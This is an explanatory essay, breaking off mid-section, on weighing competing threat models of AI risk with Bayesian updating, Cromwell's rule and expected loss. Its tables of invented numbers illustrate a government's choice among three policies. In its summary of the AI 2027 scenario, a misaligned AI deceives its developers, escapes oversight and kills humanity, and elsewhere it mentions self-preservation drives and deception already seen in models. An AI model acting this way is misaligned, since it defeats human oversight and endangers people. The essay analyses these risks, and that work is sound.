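# Weighing competing models of AI risk without giving any of them zero credence

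## The competing models of AI risk and the decision they bear on

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how large those dangers are and what they consist of. Some expect an AI system with goals of its own to seize control from humans. Others expect humans to lose control gradually, as machines take over the work through which people now influence economies and governments. Still others think AI will be like electricity or the internet and cause familiar kinds of harm. Governments have to make policy while the disagreement lasts, and a measure that protects against one of these dangers can worsen another. Using methods from statistics and decision theory, a decision-maker can give each account some weight and look for the policy that does best across all of them.

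Each of these accounts is a *threat model*, a description of how AI would lead to catastrophe that states who or what acts, by which steps, and what would prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents threat models as pathways from a hazard through an event to a harm. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is growing AI capability, the event is the displacement of human labour, and the harm is that people lose their autonomy and eventually cannot pay for basic needs. Nobody intends this outcome, and no single AI system causes it. Laying out the pathway shows where someone could intervene. In this case, most of the opportunities come later in the pathway, in how a society integrates AI and provides for its members, so testing one AI system before its release would do little.

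### Takeover, erosion and normal technology

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out the takeover model in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that are better than any human at coding, and then agents that are better at AI research too. Research speeds up fourfold at first, and two-thousandfold by the time the systems far exceed people. Humans no longer understand much of what happens inside them. The systems become *misaligned*, meaning that they acquire long-term goals nobody meant to give them, and they begin to shape their successors to serve those goals. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose it.

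From there the scenario has two endings. In one, the company continues because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The US government deploys the AI throughout the military, and once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company returns to systems whose reasoning humans can read and builds an aligned superintelligence, which leaves a small committee with power over everyone else. In this model, an identifiable agent causes the catastrophe within a short period, and people prevent it by detecting the misalignment and stopping in time. The group concedes that much of *AI 2027* is guesswork, but the model does not depend on the details. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

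In the erosion model, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a moderate shock causes collapse, without an AI takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis and the takeover story the "decisive" one. Both concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a world in 2040 where AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices serve as platforms for attacks on power grids, mass surveillance has become ordinary in democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these, but Kasirzadeh is concerned that each makes the others worse.

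Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a similar outcome could come about without a final shock. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Workers receive around 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to competitors that do not. Those that gain from the change can use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its designers, so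 making each system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both gradual accounts, argues that both assume, sometimes explicitly and sometimes tacitly, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. They do depend on this, because if AI stopped improving while people still held most jobs, nothing would drive the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

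The normal-technology model comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that a new method changes an economy only after someone builds products on it and people and organisations then change how they work. Factories took decades to profit from electric power because owners first had to redesign the whole layout of production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a comparable pace and people to stay in charge throughout, using audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access.

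They regard a catastrophe from misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that an AI system that followed instructions literally enough to cause a catastrophe would already have failed at less important tasks, so nobody would have trusted it with more important ones. Their model still includes risks from accidents, misuse, mass surveillance, inequality, and the concentration of power, but they think these systemic harms are unlikely to be existential. They describe their picture as the median outcome, not a certainty, and they leave military AI out of it.

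### Where the models conflict

A person can fear both takeover and erosion, but the reasons for expecting one outcome are often reasons for doubting another. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and to come out of it with abilities that ordinary economic speed limits would not hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor think a gradual increase in automated research is more likely, and they find the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent. The erosion model needs no sudden jump, so in that respect it is compatible with slow change. But it does require AI to replace human labour almost everywhere, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does.

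The two camps also interpret the same facts differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of them used it seldom, for a total of between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, and that adoption may therefore be slower than it was for the personal computer. The AI Futures Project replies with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. Both sides accept the 40% figure but disagree about whether to measure hours of use across a whole population or use by the boldest and most important adopters, which for the AI Futures Project means AI companies, politicians and the military. They also disagree about the deception that researchers have already observed in leading models. People who hold the takeover model see it as an early sign of a system that will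 wait for its chance to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor class it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

Some evidence does not help to distinguish between the models. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy could thrive by the usual measures while humans lose influence over it. A decade of growth and rising income from capital would therefore look like success to someone who holds the normal-technology model, but it would be little evidence against the erosion model.

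In practice, the most important conflict between the models is over policy. For example, a government might limit how many actors may hold powerful AI. If the danger is takeover, the limit helps by leaving the government fewer systems to watch. If AI is a normal technology, the same limit concentrates the market and, on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, makes the likelier harms worse. The models therefore differ on whether the limit helps or hurts, as well as on how much. The AI Futures Project thinks the trade-off is milder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because most actual proposals bind large companies or rest on treaties between states, and do not single out open-source developers.

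### Credence in a model and the probability of catastrophe

People often summarize their view of AI risk as one number, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, known informally as P(doom). That number combines two quantities for each model a person considers. The first is her *credence* in the model, meaning the probability, between 0 and 1, that she assigns to the model being true. The second is the probability of catastrophe if the model is true. Multiplying the two for each model and adding the results gives the overall probability.

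Suppose Anna gives the takeover model 10% credence and thinks that, if it is true, the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Ben gives the model 80% credence but trusts the safeguards, so he puts that chance at 5%. Both end up with a 4% risk of catastrophe from takeover, and they would give identical answers in a survey that covered only that figure. But Anna has most to learn from research into whether AI systems acquire goals of their own. Ben already mostly accepts that they do, so he has most to learn from research into how well the safeguards work.

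Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this distinction when they define a speculative risk as one where it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, but more research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements resolved which. Nuclear war, they say, is different, because its probability mostly reflects how the future happens to unfold. The AI Futures Project finds the contrast incoherent, and notes that two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war. Nuclear forecasters evidently disagree about models too, so the objection works against a sharp division between kinds of risk, but the two quantities are still distinct. Any forecast contains both, and for catastrophic misalignment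 an unusually large part of the uncertainty is about which model is true.

### How far estimates spread, and what surveys reveal about the reasons

Published estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". In the first, respondents who agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that people can simply switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. In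 the second, respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

Field also found that only 21% of respondents knew *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the AI safety literature least were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

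The evidence for that suggestion is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, and a small group that is both well read and worried can produce much of such a correlation. It is also at least as plausible that worry leads people to read about the risks as the reverse. Field's other result seems more informative. Respondents read a randomly assigned short passage, which for most of them argued that advanced technology is dangerous, and their opinions hardly changed. One short passage is a weak test, but the result is what one would expect if people disagreed because they hold different whole models, not because some of them lack a particular fact.

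Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a larger panel and a slower method. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts. For each of 24 risks, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

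The experts gave fairly similar estimates of harm in the middle of the range but very different probabilities of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, which have no historical base rate, than about risks like cybercrime, which have one. They exchanged reasons over three rounds, which exposed these differences but did not resolve them.

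Estimates differ between studies partly because the studies define catastrophe differently. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars, or a comparable intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, in one case 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The panel's estimates may also be biased upward, because people could nominate themselves and each expert rated only the risks in their own field. But definitions don't explain why members of one panel, using the same rubric, differed so much about the worst outcomes. Neither survey asked about models of misalignment and the effectiveness of safeguards separately, so we can't tell whether two panellists who differed over misalignment held different models or shared a model and differed about the safeguards.

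### Bayes' rule and expected loss

Weighing models requires a rule for updating credences on new evidence and a rule for turning credences into a choice. The updating rule uses the *likelihood* of the evidence under each model, which is how probable the evidence is if that model is true. Likelihoods are easy to confuse with credences. A burst water main makes a wet pavement very probable, but someone who sees a wet pavement should usually think rain is the more probable cause.

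*Bayes' rule* connects the two. In its simplest form it uses odds, the ratio of the credence in one model to the credence in another:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *Bayes factor* is the ratio of the evidence's probability under one model to its probability under the other. A person with credence 0.10 in takeover and 0.60 in normal technology has prior odds of 1 to 6. If she observes something twice as probable under takeover as under normal technology, the Bayes factor is 2 and her odds double to 2 to 6, or 1 to 3. An observation equally probable under both models would leave her odds at 1 to 6, even if it looked alarming.

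The *expected loss* of a policy is the average of its losses under the different models, weighted by the credence in each. The usual advice is to choose the policy with the smallest expected loss. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the expected loss is the overall probability of catastrophe.

### An illustrative choice among three policies

A hypothetical government has to choose among three policies. Under *Restrict*, only a few actors may hold the most powerful AI. Under *Spread*, access and investment in defences are both widespread. *Mix* falls between the two. The government has a credence in each of the three threat models described above. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

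| Threat model | Credence | Catastrophe under Restrict | Catastrophe under Mix | Catastrophe under Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Erosion | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Normal technology | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| **Expected risk** | | **6.4%** | **6.1%** | **7.0%** |

The takeover row is based on the idea that each additional holder of powerful AI gives a misaligned system another place to escape from. In the normal-technology row, concentration causes the harm and widespread defences help. The erosion row is the most debatable. It mildly favours Spread, on the grounds that people keep more influence when a few companies do not control everything. Someone could reasonably reverse it, since Kulveit and colleagues blame competition for much of the displacement, and wide access might intensify competition.

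The table also divides the possibilities more cleanly than the literature does, treating the models as mutually exclusive and as the only ones. In *AI 2027*, humans voluntarily hand over autonomy over a long period before any violence, which looks much like erosion. Narayanan and Kapoor say their list of systemic harms roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, although they blame the current path of capitalism while she relies more on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. Kasirzadeh offers the accumulative view as a way to reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives. The table further simplifies by counting every catastrophe as equally bad and omitting the benefits lost under Restrict.

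With these numbers, Mix has the lowest expected risk by a narrow margin: 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.015 = 0.061. Mix is not the best policy under any single model. A government certain of takeover would choose Restrict, and a government certain of either of the other models would choose Spread. Mix has the lowest expected risk because it is never far worse than the alternatives under any model.

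The same example shows why the overall probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to policy. A second government with credences of 0.01 in takeover, 0.58 in erosion and 0.41 in normal technology would also calculate a risk of about 6.1% under Mix. But it should choose Spread, which would lower its risk to about 5.5%.

How much credence in takeover does it take to change the choice? Call that credence *t*, and let erosion and normal technology share the remainder in the ratio 1 to 2, as they do in the table. The expected risks are then:

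- Restrict: 0.060 + 0.040*t*
- Mix: 0.040 + 0.210*t*
- Spread: 0.033 + 0.367*t*

Spread is best when *t* is below about 4.3%, Mix is best from there to about 11.8%, and Restrict is best above that. The government's 10% is close to the upper threshold, so evidence only slightly more than 1.2 times as probable under takeover as under each of the other models would make Restrict the best choice. For Spread to become the best choice, the evidence would have to be less than 0.4 times as probable under takeover as under each of the others.

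## Why no model should start at zero, and what a small credence costs

In the example, a government that gives takeover any credence below about 4.3% should choose Spread. Credences of 4%, one in a million and exactly zero therefore all lead to the same policy today. They differ once new evidence arrives, because evidence can raise the first two credences but not a credence of zero.

### Cromwell's rule

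In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed *Cromwell's rule*, under which no claim should get a prior probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic settles it. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who appealed to the Church of Scotland to ["think it possible you may be mistaken"]() (as worded in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*). The exception for logic covers claims about the millionth digit of π, for example, which a long calculation can establish.

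No model should start at a probability of zero, because no evidence could then raise it. Bayes' rule multiplies a model's prior by the likelihood of the evidence, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out the same thing in odds form, where prior odds of 0 to 1 remain 0 to 1 after any finite Bayes factor. But a prior of one in a million corresponds to odds of 1 to 999,999, which a Bayes factor of a million turns into almost exactly even odds. That evidence can accumulate gradually, since twenty independent observations, each twice as probable under the model as under its rivals, have a combined Bayes factor of slightly more than a million.

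Lindley liked to illustrate this with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes him recommending that we give the claim a probability of perhaps one in a million, because someone who starts at zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came home with the cheese.

Suppose the hypothetical government makes two independent observations, one after the other, each 1,000 times as probable under takeover as under either of the other models. The table, again using invented numbers, shows the government's credence in takeover and its best policy at each stage.

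| Starting credence in takeover | Best policy at the start | After one observation | After two observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mix | 99.1%, Restrict | over 99.9%, Restrict |
| 0.1% | Spread | 50%, Restrict | 99.9%, Restrict |
| One in a million | Spread | 0.1%, Spread | 50%, Restrict |
| Zero | Spread | 0%, Spread | 0%, Spread |

A zero also makes some disagreements impossible to settle. If two scientists each give some probability to both of their hypotheses, Lindley notes, they can look for an experiment whose result would bring them together. No experiment can do that if one of them is certain that the other's hypothesis is false. The scientist who is certain won't find the problem by examining her own probabilities, either. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which shows that every Bayesian is certain that her probabilities will match the observed frequencies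 in the long run. Even a badly mistaken Bayesian is certain of this, because she calculates the certainty from the same mistaken probabilities.

### How zeros enter unnoticed

People rarely assign zero probability on purpose. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist assumes that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, she still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. By fixing the chance at one half, she gave every other value a probability of zero without ever considering a biased coin.

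A second scientist treats the chance of a one as unknown, so he learns from the run of zeros. But if ones and zeros alternate perfectly, he too will keep predicting about one half, because he assumed that each digit is independent of the last. A third scientist, who lets each digit depend on the one before it, learns the alternation but fails on a sequence that repeats 011. Each of them has ruled out some possibility, and only someone with a larger model can see the omission.

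The same thing can happen inside a threat model. A forecaster who broadly accepts the takeover model might put all her credence on AI speeding up AI research by between 1 and 10 times. That gives zero probability to the two-thousandfold speed-up in *AI 2027*. If research did become that fast, her estimate would rise towards 10 but never pass it.

A model can also be missing from the list. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* distinguishes between giving a possibility zero probability and giving it no probability at all, but in practice people often treat a possibility with no probability as if it had zero. The three credences in the example add up to 1, so the government will act as if a model in which rival states fight a war over AI had zero credence, even though it never assigned that model a credence. Reserving some credence for the catch-all hypothesis that the true model is not on the list prevents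 this.

Some zeros are only due to rounding. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.4% chance, but answers in whole percentage points, will enter 0. Anyone who then uses that 0 in a calculation is treating the catastrophe as impossible. Under some rules for combining opinions, a single 0 makes the whole group's estimate zero.

Finally, an adviser may strike out a scenario because it sounds like science fiction. If the adviser removes takeover from the government's list and shares its 10% between the other models, erosion has a credence of one third and normal technology two thirds. The expected risk becomes 6.0% under Restrict, 4.0% under Mix and 3.3% under Spread, so the best policy changes from Mix to Spread. The government now believes it has almost halved its risk, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but if the original credences were reasonable, switching to Spread has raised the risk to 7.0%.

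### The philosophical case for the rule

Philosophers use the term *regularity* for the requirement that a rational person give every genuine possibility some positive credence. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* reviews three reasons for accepting it. One is that credence should reflect the strength of the evidence, and evidence for a claim that could be false is never strong enough to justify certainty.

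Another argument against zero credence comes from betting. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, both writing in 1955, thought a rational person should avoid any set of bets on which she might lose and could not possibly gain. Someone with zero credence in the takeover model would consider $100 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the model is false and nothing if it is true, even though she could lose her $100 and could not gain anything.

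David Lewis and Brian Skyrms appealed to open-mindedness. Lewis wrote that violating regularity amounts to "a firm resolve to never change your mind", and Skyrms made the related point that updating by Bayes' rule can't lower a credence of 1.

The betting argument is the least persuasive for policy, since a person who thinks a bet is merely fair can decline it. Open-mindedness matters more because a government will keep making decisions about AI for decades, and it will have far more evidence later than it has now.

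### Objections from infinity, and a more practical one

Most of the objections concern infinite sets of possibilities. Suppose an infinitely fine dart is equally likely to hit any point on a board. If every point had the same positive probability, enough of them would together have a probability greater than 1, so each must have probability zero, yet the dart will hit one of them. Giving the points unequal probabilities doesn't help. At most 10 points can have a probability above one tenth, at most 100 can have one above a hundredth, and so on, so only countably many points can have a positive probability, and the board has uncountably many. More generally, Hájek (2003) proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many "trouble spots", where a genuine possibility has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, a vague one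 or none.

An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and Lewis and Skyrms both proposed using infinitesimals to defend regularity. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. An endless run of heads starting today requires one more head than an endless run starting tomorrow, so it should be half as probable. But the two runs are the same kind of event, so they should be equally probable. Only zero equals half of itself, so the probability would have to be zero, and infinitesimals seem not to help. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, thinks the argument is mistaken because, with infinitesimals, shifting the sequence changes its probability. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, objects that infinitesimals make distinctions too fine to exist among anyone's credences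 in ordinary propositions.

None of this affects a finite list of threat models, because every model on it can have a positive credence. Lindley stated his requirement for quantities with finitely many values, and for continuous quantities he asked only that the probability density never be zero. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, adds that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice. He thinks some other cases do, but that ordinary probability theory can handle them.

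The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. On a log-odds scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount, and certainty is infinitely far away, so nobody could reach it by observation. Critics answered that probability theory needs both numbers. A coin has probability 0 of landing both heads and tails on one toss, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. The critics are right about the mathematics, but they mostly accept Cromwell's rule for empirical claims, which include threat models.

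*Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) raises the objection that does apply to short lists. It argues that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could give every coherent hypothesis a positive probability. Real people can't think of every hypothesis, and they can't always tell which ones are coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, find the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent. If they were right, and if the takeover model depended on that notion, logic would rule the model out and the rule would permit a zero. But their claim rests on a philosophical argument, not a calculation like the one for a digit of π. Since the argument could contain a mistake, it justifies a low credence in takeover rather than zero.

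### When a small credence decides the policy

Cromwell's rule permits any credence above zero, and for many purposes the exact figure hardly matters. Lindley shows that ignoring a possibility with a small probability changes a person's other probabilities by less than twice that amount. In the example, a government with a 0.1% credence in takeover calculates a risk of 3.37% under Spread, compared with 3.33% if it ignored takeover.

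This reassurance applies to probabilities, not to losses. The example has so far counted every catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose instead that a catastrophe under takeover is *k* times as bad as one under the other models, and call the credence in takeover *t*, as before. If one of the other models is true, choosing Mix over Spread adds about 0.67 percentage points of risk. If takeover is true, it removes 15 points. Mix therefore has the smaller expected loss when

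0.15 × *k* × *t* > 0.0067 × (1 − *t*)

With *t* at 0.1%, this happens once *k* is above about 45. Once *k* is above about 133, the government should choose Restrict, and would then be basing its policy on a model it considers 99.9% likely to be false.

Factors of this size are easy to justify. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the takeover in *AI 2027* kills everyone. If only deaths count and the population is 8 billion, *k* could be 8,000. A credence of one in 180,000 would be enough to rule out Spread, and one in 60,000 would be enough for Restrict. The government would have to know whether its credence was closer to one in 50,000 or one in 200,000, and nobody can judge a threat model that precisely. Also counting the people who might have lived in later centuries would make the thresholds far smaller.

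### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging". In his version, according to the EA Forum, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 expected happy days, and Pascal, who maximizes expected value, hands over the wallet. The argument works with finite quantities because the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubt.

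Robin Hanson proposed giving larger promises smaller probabilities through a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how many people it would put in one person's power. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's criticism that the penalty could also suppress such hypotheses when they are probable enough to take seriously. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue and raises another difficulty. Pascal can protect his wallet by choosing a formula that makes the probability shrink faster than the promises grow, but his only reason for choosing it is that it protects his wallet.

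They do have a good Bayesian reply to the mugger himself. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need 10 livres, so asking for the money is evidence that he lacks those powers.

At a credence of 10%, concern about takeover is not a mugging of this kind. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on large risks to voting, where people accept a small chance of making a difference without thinking they have been tricked. The comparison is fair for governments, whose decisions can shift the risk by whole percentage points, but weaker for individuals. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) constructs a mugging that involves no magic, only plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action might affect it.

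### Recklessness, timidity and fanaticism

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty arises for any way of ranking uncertain prospects, not just expected value. In the paper's story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra years.

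Every theory of how to rank such prospects has one of three unattractive implications. A *reckless* theory implies that every trade in the series is worth making, and so that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently large reward. A *timid* theory implies that one of the trades is not worth making, because at some point no increase in the reward, however vast, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas note that the same trilemma arises for bad outcomes, where a reckless person accepts many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minute chance of sufficiently many more.

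The usual way to be timid is to limit how much value an outcome can have. For catastrophes, this means limiting how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this limit, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A limit also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If enough good things had happened in distant galaxies, the total would be close to the maximum, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would have almost no value.

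Recklessness has its own problems, because a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty and conflicts with plausible principles for comparing prospects. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who maximizes expected utility when unsure which theory of value is correct has to be reckless if she gives recklessness any credence at all.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts the reckless conclusion, which it calls fanaticism. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) gives the version that applies to disasters, which is that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme enough disaster is even worse. Wilkinson grants that this is counterintuitive but does not trust the intuition. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in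 a million. In other studies he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

He mainly argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, because anyone who rejects it must accept one of two odd results. Either their ranking of two gambles can change when all the stakes are multiplied by the same number, or, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, they would never prefer an astronomical reward at the lower probability to a trivial reward at the higher one.

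In Wilkinson's last argument, a woman judges a risky option to be no better than a safe one. She cares about the total value of the world, including whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which she is very uncertain about. Wilkinson shows that, if her uncertainty has the right shape, adding it to both options gives the risky one at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. She then has to prefer the risky option. But she knows that if she spent years on archaeology and learned what had happened there, she would again judge the risky option no better, whatever she found.

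Her preference depends on her ignorance of events that her choice can't affect. This is a real drawback of rejecting fanaticism, though it arises only under a very particular kind of uncertainty.

These arguments are about extremes, where probabilities shrink and stakes grow without limit. A government could reject fanaticism and still let a credence of 0.1% determine its policy. If it treated human extinction as the worst possible outcome, and as 8,000 times as bad as the loss of a million lives, its losses would have a limit, but the threshold would still be one in 180,000. A limit helps only if it is low, and a low limit on how much human extinction matters would need its own defence.

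### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more direct solution is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and named it "Nicolausian discounting". It is compatible with Cromwell's rule as long as people apply it to decisions and not to beliefs. A government can ignore a credence of one in a million when it chooses a policy, but keep the figure on record and start to count it if evidence raises it above the threshold.

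Beckstead and Thomas consider the common version of the proposal fatally flawed, because the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose the government ignores any outcome with a credence below 0.05% and gives takeover a credence of 0.1%, so takeover counts. An analyst then divides takeover into four variants, according to whether the AI escapes from an American company, a Chinese company, an army or a university, each with a credence of 0.025%. All four fall below the threshold, so the government ignores takeover, although only the description has changed. With a fine enough description, every outcome falls below the threshold, and it is unclear what ignoring all of them would mean.

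Their repair, which they call *tail discounting*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and disregards both extremes, except to break ties. Only the total probability of an extreme matters, so splitting a scenario into variants makes no difference. In the example, a takeover catastrophe has a probability of 0.04% under Spread, 0.025% under Mix and 0.01% under Restrict, so a threshold of 0.05% would exclude it in every case. But Beckstead and Thomas think this leads to an especially implausible form of timidity. Ignored risks also add up over repeated decisions. A hundred independent decisions, each with an ignored 0.04% chance of catastrophe, have a combined chance of about 4%.

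Nobody has a principled way to set the threshold below which a probability can be treated as zero, and for AI risk its exact value may not matter much. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for giving great weight to the far future. Similarly, discounting would rule out a threat scenario with a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, but a policymaker who wanted to exclude AI takeover at 0.1% would need a threshold so high that it also excluded many risks people routinely insure against.

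### Extreme models that favour opposite policies

The high-stakes model had so much influence in the calculations above partly because they included no other high-stakes model. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal makes the same mistake. He considers the remote chance of a vast reward if he gives up his wallet, but not the remote chance that some other stranger will reward him for keeping it. If the two possibilities are equally probable and equally valuable, they cancel out, and Pascal can keep his money without abandoning expected value.

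Restrict also carries an extreme risk. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee gains power over everyone else. Suppose the government adds a fourth model, in which whoever controls the most powerful AI establishes a permanent tyranny, with a probability of 40% under Restrict, 25% under Mix and 10% under Spread. Suppose it considers this tyranny as bad as a takeover and gives the new model the same credence as the takeover model, 0.1%. Together, the two models then add the same expected loss to every policy, so the choice depends only on the ordinary models, and Spread is best however large the stakes.

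Exact cancellation depends on the invented numbers. Hiller and Hasan allow people to disregard a remote possibility only when there is no more reason to expect it than its opposite. They don't extend this to small risks supported by evidence, such as the harm from one car's emissions. If the government gave permanent tyranny half the credence it gives takeover, the takeover model would still determine the choice for large enough stakes, but *k* would have to exceed about 89 instead of 45 for Mix to be better than Spread.

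## Averaging the models by their posterior probabilities

The expected risks in the example are already averages over the three threat models, but the weights are the credences the government started with. *Bayesian model averaging* replaces those weights with posterior probabilities. Models that predicted the evidence well get more weight in the forecast and models that predicted it badly get less, but the forecast doesn't have to rely on a single model. Statisticians usually learn the method from a 1999 tutorial by Jennifer Hoeting and three colleagues.

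### How the averaging works

Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, set out the method for any list of models. It has four steps:

1. Give each model a prior probability.
2. Calculate each model's *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability it gave to the evidence. If the model leaves some of its own numbers open, average over their possible values, weighted by how plausible the model makes each value.
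3. Multiply each prior by the marginal likelihood and divide by the sum of these products. The results are the posterior probabilities.
4. Update each model's open numbers on the same evidence, let each model make its own prediction, and average the predictions using the posterior probabilities as weights.

In symbols, for models numbered *k* and evidence E:

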